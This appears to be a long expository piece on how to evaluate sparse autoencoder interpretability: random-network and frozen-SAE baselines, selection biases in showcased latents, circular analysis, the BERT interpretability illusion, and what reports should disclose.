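Latents from random networks tended to have low entropy at every layer, while entropy in the trained networks rose in later layers. Entropy was consistently high in the noise control. High entropy alone therefore doesn't indicate an abstract concept, because a latent that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a single meaning either. The "coff" latent would have an entropy of 0 if it fired only on that token, even though it responds to both coffee shops and coffins.

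Entropy is more useful in combination with the interpretability score. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse scores. The trained version also contained latents with high entropy *and* high scores, which fire on many different tokens that a single label still describes. These are closer to what researchers hope an SAE will find, and an average over all latents can hide them. Consider an invented example:

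| Network | Single-token latents | Their score | Other latents | Their score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Trained | 40% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The average scores are equal, although most of the trained network's latents respond to something broader than a single token and almost none of the random network's do.

This largely reconciles the result with the 2023 control. Both studies found single-token latents in networks with random weights. Bricken and colleagues read these latents, gave them little credit and looked for something richer. The fuzzing test gives full credit to any label that predicts where a latent activates, however simple the latent is. The location of the SAE may also matter. The 2023 SAE was trained on the outputs of neurons, but Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding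 forward from the input. A latent for one token is probably easier to find there, even when every later layer is random.

### How random weights can preserve structure

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why an SAE finds anything in a random network. The first is that the text may already have a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. Suppose an activation vector is a mixture of a few concept directions, **x** = **Dz**, where the columns of **D** are the directions and **z** holds the strength of each concept. Multiplying **x** by any weight matrix **W** gives (**WD**)**z**, which changes the directions but leaves the strengths in **z** the same. In the earlier colour example, doubling the first coordinate moves red from (1, 0) to (2, 0), and a dark red made of one third of a unit of red is still one third of the new red vector.

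The second possible explanation is that random layers make their input look sparser than it was. When the researchers passed word vectors through a small random network with a ReLU, SAEs could reconstruct the output with fewer or weaker activations than they needed for the input. The researchers found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in full language models.

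### Recovering directions that are known in advance

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests the SAE instead of the network. Galichin and Dontsov, who had reported the reasoning latents discussed earlier, are among the researchers who wrote it.

Their first experiment used artificial data whose true features were known. They chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by mixing about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic of two settings, some directions occurred in about 6% of data points and others in only one in 300,000.

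All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true directions. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, and nearly all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent.

The low figures count every direction equally, as a uniform audit does. The most frequent 9% of these directions account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE that found only those would still cover much of the data. This helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct the data well but recover few of the directions. But frequency can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers made all directions equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE recovered just 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

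The directions in this experiment occur independently, unlike most concepts in text. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial benchmark with correlated concepts. TopK again came closest to the true directions, but the researchers caution that its advantage may not hold for language models.

### SAEs with parts frozen at random

For the second experiment, they trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with certain parts held at or near their random starting values:

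- a frozen decoder, whose directions never change;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values;
- a frozen encoder, in which only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points.

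The headline figures compare the best frozen SAE on each measure with the fully trained one. Interpretability was 0.87 against 0.90, as measured by detection on 200 random latents from each SAE. The other measures come from different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
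| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test swaps latent values between two names, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether one attribute changes while the others stay the same.

In 30 comparisons with frozen SAEs, across three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, was significantly better at finding concepts in 21, and was significantly better at editing in 20. The abstract's claim that the frozen baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although some of the gaps are surprisingly small.

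The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Training can move a latent a long way towards a real concept, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. If the directions were purely random, the closest of Gemma's 73,728 latents to a given concept would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it. Tighter limits allow less movement, but at a minimum cosine of 0.95 the editing score fell only to 0.68.

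Freezing the encoder is the stricter test of interpretability, because detection scores depend on when a latent fires, and the encoder determines that. Both versions with a restricted decoder can still learn which texts to respond to. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Detection scores can therefore distinguish a learned encoder from a random one, but they are weaker evidence that the decoder directions are right. Those directions matter to anyone who wants to follow decoder neighbours or steer the model.

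Even so, 30% of a large dictionary is enough to fill a list of hand-picked examples. The researchers looked through the best-scoring latents from their frozen SAEs and found convincing examples, including one for words "expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

### Adding a baseline to an audit or a search

An audit can use a network with random weights to help show whether training the language model made the SAE's latents more interpretable. It can also use a partly frozen SAE to help show whether training the part that was frozen would make them more interpretable. The sanity-check study recommends training all three frozen versions with the same data and settings as the real SAE, repeating the training with several seeds, and comparing each measure separately.

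Comparing a trained network with a random one takes a larger sample than auditing one dictionary. Suppose raters call 70 of 100 latents from a trained network clean, and 60 of 100 from one with random weights. The difference is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true difference could be zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the raters would need about 350 latents from each network.

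Targeted search also needs a baseline. The researchers used contrastive selection to choose a single latent for detecting a concept. With a frozen encoder, this still gave 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 72% for the trained SAE. They point out that some of the tens of thousands of latents in a large dictionary will match a concept by chance. A prompt search for "papers" would also succeed in the untrained Pythia model, and its top examples would look clean.

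Some of the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge latent is much harder to reproduce with random weights. The pictures and the texts in different languages that activate it have little in common before the model processes them, so there is no obvious reason why a random network would represent them alike. The latent's effect on the output is further evidence that the trained model uses this direction, though the editing scores of the soft-frozen SAEs suggest that such tests also need a baseline.

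A trained network may still use a latent that looks no better than its baseline. For example, it could use a latent for "papers" to predict what follows the word. But a clear label can't establish that, because an untrained network can produce a latent with the same label.

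## Why targeted search makes a dictionary look cleaner than it is

Researchers can find convincing latents even in an SAE whose encoder is frozen at random values, so a page of good examples is weak evidence about the rest of a dictionary. Four things can make that page look better than the dictionary as a whole: filtering, several tries, top examples and different denominators. None of them requires carelessness or dishonesty. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

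### Filtering

Suppose 40% of a dictionary's latents are clean. A search displays half of the clean latents but only 5% of the others, because people pass over latents they can't make sense of. Bayes' rule gives the clean share of what readers see:

$$P(\text{clean} \mid \text{shown}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.20}{0.23} \approx 0.87$$

In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the search would display 200 of the 400 clean ones and 30 of the 600 others, so 87% of the displayed latents would be clean. Real searches display a much smaller share of latents, but for a given dictionary this percentage depends only on the ratio between the two display rates. Displaying 0.5% of the clean latents and 0.05% of the others would also give 87%.

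The same search makes very different dictionaries look alike:

| Clean share of the invented dictionary | Clean share of the latents shown |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 80% | 98% |

To estimate what share of a dictionary is clean from the latents a report shows, a reader needs to know how many times more likely the search was to display a clean latent than an unclean one. If 90% of the latents shown are clean, then 75% of the dictionary is clean if that ratio was 3, but only about 15% if it was 50. Reports rarely include enough information to estimate the ratio.

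A filter can favour interpretable latents even when it isn't meant to. *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) ranks latents by how many groups of similar companies they are important for. The top 1% were 80% interpretable under one way of grouping the companies and 77% under another, compared with 62% for the average latent. If these percentages are shares of latents, an interpretable latent was 2 to 2.5 times as likely as an uninterpretable one to reach the top 1%. The ranking is sensible for studying companies, but the 80% figure overstates how interpretable the whole dictionary is.

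### Several tries

A prompt search usually produces several candidates, and the searcher needs only one. Suppose five latents fire strongly on the chosen token, and each has an independent 30% chance of looking clean. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

After searching for 100 concepts this way, the researcher would have a clean-looking latent for about 83 of them, although only 30% of the candidates looked clean. If the researcher rewords each prompt twice and gets five new candidates each time, the success rate rises to 99.5%.

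Candidates from one prompt are rarely independent. For example, the five latents for the token "Bridge" are all about closely related words and places. If all five candidates always looked clean or unclean together, the chance of success would stay at 30%, so a real search probably falls between 30% and 83%.

A candidate can also look clean without being clean. Suppose a tenth of the candidates are clean and always look it, and two ninths of the rest look clean by luck. Each candidate still has a 30% chance of looking clean, so the search still finds one that looks clean 83% of the time, but only a third of the latents it displays are clean.

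Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They analysed many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some regions appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older Google language model. Some components of its activations correlated significantly with whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper deliberately omits a standard correction, which it says should remove these correlations.

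*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians could develop such corrections for researchers who screen thousands of neurons. For SAE latents, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a method based on knockoffs, which are artificial variables that resemble the real ones but have no link of their own to the outcome. If a selection method picks many knockoffs, many of the real variables it picks are probably false positives. This helps rule out latents that match a concept by chance, but a latent with a real link to a concept can still respond to other things.

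### Top examples

Suppose a latent fires on 10,000 tokens in a collection of text. The 500 strongest activations are all on the concept, but only a tenth of the other 9,500 are. Its specificity is

$$\frac{500 + 0.1 \times 9{,}500}{10{,}000} = \frac{1{,}450}{10{,}000} = 14.5\%$$

The top 20 examples would all be on the concept, but only about three of 20 activations drawn at random would be. A threshold that kept only the 500 strongest activations would raise specificity to 100%, but it would also discard about two thirds of the activations that were on the concept.

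*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) measured a related effect by scoring labels on a mix of top and random text fragments, and on random fragments alone. Scores were significantly lower on random fragments alone, though latents still beat the alternatives. The drop probably overstates the problem. Sparse latents rarely fire on random fragments, so small samples tend to underestimate how well a label fits.

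*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) tried to remove weak activations by making each latent either fully on or fully off. Some latents fired extremely often and were uninterpretable, which cancelled out the gains elsewhere. The paper concludes that the method moved the ambiguity instead of removing it, and warns that its interpretability scores can overestimate how interpretable latents are.

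A high score doesn't guarantee that a latent represents a single concept. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025), the ten best-scoring latents from one SAE include one labelled "legal terminology, prostaglandins, sociodemographic factors".

Reading only the strongest activations also makes filtering less effective, because more unclean latents will pass. In the filtering example, the search displayed only 5% of the unclean latents. If 30% pass instead, only 53% of the displayed latents would be clean, but all of them would look clean to a reader who saw the same examples.

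Drawing latents at random doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Token Scale* sampled 1,000 latents uniformly from each complete dictionary and counted all of them in the pass rate. For each latent, a blinded judge read ten strongly activating contexts, all from different held-out documents. A latent passed if one stable concept explained at least six of the contexts and no simple rule about wording did. The pass rate was 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE and 34.8% for one trained on chunks of text.

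These rates aren't estimates of the clean share as defined here. The wording rule excludes latents that respond cleanly to one word. Using strong contexts also lets in latents that are messy at lower activations, so the invented latent with a specificity of 14.5% could easily pass.

### Different denominators

Suppose a search through a dictionary of a million latents finds clean latents for 80 of 100 concepts. The search succeeded for 80% of the concepts, but if it found one latent for each of those 80, it identified clean latents making up only 0.008% of the dictionary.

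Two very different dictionaries could give this result. In one, those 80 latents are the only clean ones. In the other, every latent is clean, but the dictionary has no latent for the remaining 20 concepts. Searching for more concepts from the same list would give a more precise estimate of how many the dictionary covers, but wouldn't distinguish the two dictionaries.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general error as a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. The 60% figure for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet is a share of concepts, the audit in the 2023 paper scored intervals of activation, and specificity is a share of one latent's activations. None of these can substitute for the share of latents that are clean.

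### Selecting and confirming with the same data

The four mechanisms can make a showcase unrepresentative even when everything it reports about its latents is accurate. A different problem arises when researchers use the same data to choose a result and to confirm it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". They distinguish it from selectively reporting accurate results because double dipping distorts the results themselves.

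One example used brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select locations where activity differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, using one half to train a decoder and the other to test it. The decoder appeared to identify both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy.

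The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. The researchers had used all the data to choose locations, which favoured those where the two halves happened to agree. When they chose locations with separate data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. Accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that effect was an artefact of the circular analysis. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%, so that effect was real but had been exaggerated.

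Kriegeskorte and colleagues then checked all 134 brain-imaging papers of this kind published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They don't think all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims, since some distortions may have been small and some affected only minor results. But they call circularity "the error that beautifies results" because it makes data look more consistent with the hypothesis used to select them.

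A hypothetical contrastive search shows how this can happen with latents. A dictionary has 16,384 latents, and each fires at random on half of all texts. Real latents usually fire much less often, but this keeps the arithmetic simple. A researcher has ten texts with a property and ten without, and looks for latents that fire only on the texts with the property. Each latent has a 0.13% chance of being right on at least 17 of the 20 texts, so about 21 latents would do so by chance. The best would probably be right on 18. On 20 new texts, that latent would be right on 10 on average.

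Held-out texts help only if they play no part in the selection. Baker's published algorithm for image models ranks latents before it splits the images, and the same order gave misleading results with the brain decoder. However, the later removal tests on the image models used new images.

Picking the latents with the best scores and then publishing those scores is also circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience. If researchers group neurons by their activity at the start of an experiment, the least active ones will tend to become more active even if the experiment has no effect on average, because some of them were only temporarily quiet. Likewise, if latents score 0.70 on average and half the variance in their scores is due to luck, latents chosen for scoring 0.95 would average only about 0.83 when tested again.

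*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly reuses data in this way. It ranks latents by their average activation on their 50 strongest image patches, then picks several with different appearances, including latents for landing gear and cockpits. It tests the effect of removing each latent only on that latent's same 50 patches. Strong activation doesn't guarantee that removing a latent will change the model's prediction, so the test isn't fully circular. But it measures each latent's effect where that effect is likely to be largest, and the result may not hold for weaker activations.

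*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) uses the term more broadly, for analyses that present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this has affected more than 3,000 studies in his field over a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a model that already includes the known facts. For a latent that fires on the word "papers", the known fact is that the language model receives that word as input, so the random networks in the last section are a reasonable baseline.

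### An earlier illusion in BERT

Before SAEs became popular, researchers knew the danger of relying on top examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of the neurons they examined in BERT's final layer. They repeated this with four collections of text.

Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on questions from Quora. Its top sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering collection described historical events and began with dates. Its top sentences from novels showed characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set looked consistent, but nobody could have guessed one pattern from another. On average, the neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

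The researchers also tested whether people find patterns too easily. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets read | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random sentences rarely produced patterns, so the ones in the top examples weren't mainly imaginary. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding one was no evidence that a neuron was special. The standard was also fairly low, because three matching sentences out of ten could count as a pattern.

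Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together in its activation space, and each collection fills its own region. So the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction doesn't track that topic. In another collection, the furthest sentences come from a different region and share a different topic.

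They also found some directions that had the same meaning in all four collections. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the word-neuron pairs they tested. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons, because training pushes them to stay off most of the time. A random direction in BERT has a value for every sentence, so it always has ten highest-scoring sentences. But the "coff" latent shows that the illusion can still occur in SAEs, and the advice to test an interpretation on several collections of text applies to latents too.

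### Which searches are affected most

Most search methods involve several of these problems, but each has a main weakness:

| Search method | Main weakness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking activations on a prompt | Several tries | The searcher can read several candidates and reword the prompt |
| Following decoder neighbours | Filtering | The search starts from a latent that someone already found convincing |
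| Searching automated labels | Top examples | Labels often come from strong activations, and the results list hides the rest |
| Contrastive selection | Several tries and circular analysis | The method picks the best of the whole dictionary, often on a single collection of texts |
| Ranking by effect on the output | Circular analysis | One prompt often supplies both the ranking and the evidence |

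Targeted searches all start from concepts or prompts, so their success rates may be shares of those rather than of latents. A uniform random audit avoids filtering and can report a share of latents directly. It can still make latents look cleaner than they are if raters see only the top-activating examples, or if they can keep proposing descriptions until one fits.

These weaknesses need different remedies. A prompt search mainly needs a record of what the searcher rejected, and a contrastive search needs new texts. Reading weak activations is the most useful check on a label search, and it would also help with the coffee latents, since several of their labels left out a second meaning or an important condition.

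### The case for targeted search

The strongest argument for showcasing selected examples is that many important questions are about whether something exists. In 2024, it was unclear whether SAEs would find abstract, interpretable latents in a large commercial model. A few well-tested examples could answer that, regardless of what share of the millions of other latents was clean. Templeton and colleagues leave "strong claims (such as most features being interpretable)" to a later section of their report.

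Researchers also often put showcased latents through much harder tests than latents in an audit. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fires on a function called "bar" if its code adds or just calls another function that adds, but not if the code multiplies. It was among the ten latents with the highest attribution when the model had to run code containing a function that adds. When the researchers clamped it to five times its maximum, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as if it added them, and answered 3.

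Together, these tests are strong evidence that the latent represents addition, and it would be hard to reach the same confidence by reading 20 randomly chosen activations. The same report has no comparable tests for its random samples. An audit could include such tests, but designing several experiments for each of 100 latents would take a long time, and it isn't obvious how to test a latent that nobody understands.

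Causal tests can be misleading too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that latents chosen for their large ablation effects often mostly rebuild a single dominant direction in the model's activations. Many of these latents depend on the training seed. A large effect is therefore weaker evidence than an effect that matches the proposed meaning, as with the addition latent. Very strong steering can also break the output. When Ronge and colleagues set the steering coefficient to −50, even latents with "coffee" in their labels produced strings of unrelated fragments.

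Another argument is that a uniform sample gives every latent equal weight, regardless of its importance. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries include latents for particular positions in a list, whatever the list contains, as well as latents for insecure code. Someone looking for security problems may care only about the insecure-code latents, and would find a thorough test of one of them more useful than an accurate average over millions of latents. A random sample would also probably miss the relevant latent, because finding one of a handful in a million can take hundreds of thousands of draws.

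Targeted search is a reasonable way to show that a latent exists, to study it, or to find one to use as a tool, but only if the searcher tests the chosen latent on data that wasn't used to choose it. It doesn't show what most latents are like, because even a thoroughly tested latent can come from a dictionary that is mostly uninterpretable.

### From "some" to "most"

Researchers often state both kinds of claim in similar words. The first key result of the Claude 3 Sonnet report is that "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". This is true if SAEs produce some interpretable latents, but a reader could easily take it to mean that their latents are usually interpretable. The title *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* has the same ambiguity. Bricken and colleagues say they extract "a large number" of interpretable latents,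 without giving a count or a percentage.

The Sonnet report goes further in another key result, which says that "the resulting features are highly abstract: multilingual, multimodal" and that they generalise between concrete and abstract references. Taken literally, this covers all the latents, but the report's survey includes many that fire on basic code syntax or list positions. The body of the report usually makes the weaker claim that *many* latents have these properties. Even "many" gives little idea of the share in a dictionary with 12 million live latents.

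Angsten's high expectations for his replication show that readers can make the same mistake even when the wording doesn't encourage it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that weak validation permits strong claims, and that these claims then influence what data researchers choose next. It also notes that finding useful latents in some models doesn't mean a few latents can explain every behaviour.

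Critics can make the opposite mistake if they treat a hand-picked failure, such as the coffin latent, as typical.

### When search makes a dictionary look worse

Targeted search can also return latents for particular words and miss the concept, even when the dictionary contains it. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a text in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels" for the model to complete. They measured how much each latent affected the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effects, one responds to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness.

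Ranking by average activation again put the latent for wanting to be alone first, leaving aside several that fired on the marker at the start of the text. But the next two respond to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". The sadness latent wasn't among the top three, perhaps because the text never mentions sadness and the model has to infer it. Someone who read only those three might have concluded that the model hadn't represented John's mood, or that the dictionary had no latent for it.

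Contrastive selection can fail in the same way if latents that respond to a few inserted tokens rank above a latent for the concept. Many of Ma and colleagues' candidates were latents that respond to a few inserted tokens.

Missed latents and false matches can partly cancel out in a success rate. Suppose a dictionary has a clean latent for 90 of 100 concepts, and the search finds two thirds of them, or 60. For three of the other ten concepts, the searcher accepts a latent that only looks right. The reported coverage would be 63%, when the true coverage is 90%. If the dictionary instead had clean latents for only 30 concepts, the search would find 20, and false matches for 43 of the other 70 would bring the reported coverage to the same 63%. Without separate estimates of both kinds of error, we can't tell whether a success rate is too high or too low.

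### What a report should state

A showcase is much more useful if readers can see how the researchers produced it. Four pieces of information would address most of the problems above:

1. **The search used.** A report should give the prompts, tokens, keywords or sets of texts, the ranking formula, and any changes the researchers made after seeing the first results.
2. **The candidates inspected and rejected.** It should say how many latents someone read, how many they rejected, and why. A mismatch with the concept is a different reason from a mixture of meanings.
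3. **A random sample beside the showcase.** The same people should rate both with the same rubric, and the report should define the set they sampled from and keep every draw in the denominator.
4. **Tests on fresh data.** The researchers should fix the label first, then test it on texts that played no part in finding the latent or writing the label.

New tests of specificity should sample activations at random from the latent's whole range. If all 60 activations in a sample are on the concept, researchers can be about 95% confident that specificity is at least 95%. To test sensitivity, they need texts about the concept that they collected without using the latent. Both tests should use more than one collection of texts, as the BERT study recommends.

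*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, recommends that researchers say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and explain how their experiment supports it. It also recommends that they list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For a steered latent, one assumption is that pushing it far beyond its normal range has the same kind of effect as its ordinary activity. Testing several strengths within the normal range would be a reasonable check.

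A report could give most of the basic information in a few sentences. In a hypothetical example, researchers searched for 40 concepts with three prompts each and read the top five latents for each prompt, for a total of 600 candidates. They rejected 520 that didn't match the concept and 20 that mixed several meanings, then displayed 8 of the remaining 60. The same raters judged 41 of 100 randomly drawn live latents to be clean, which gives a 95% interval of 32% to 51%. Readers could then appreciate the eight examples without assuming that the other latents are as good.
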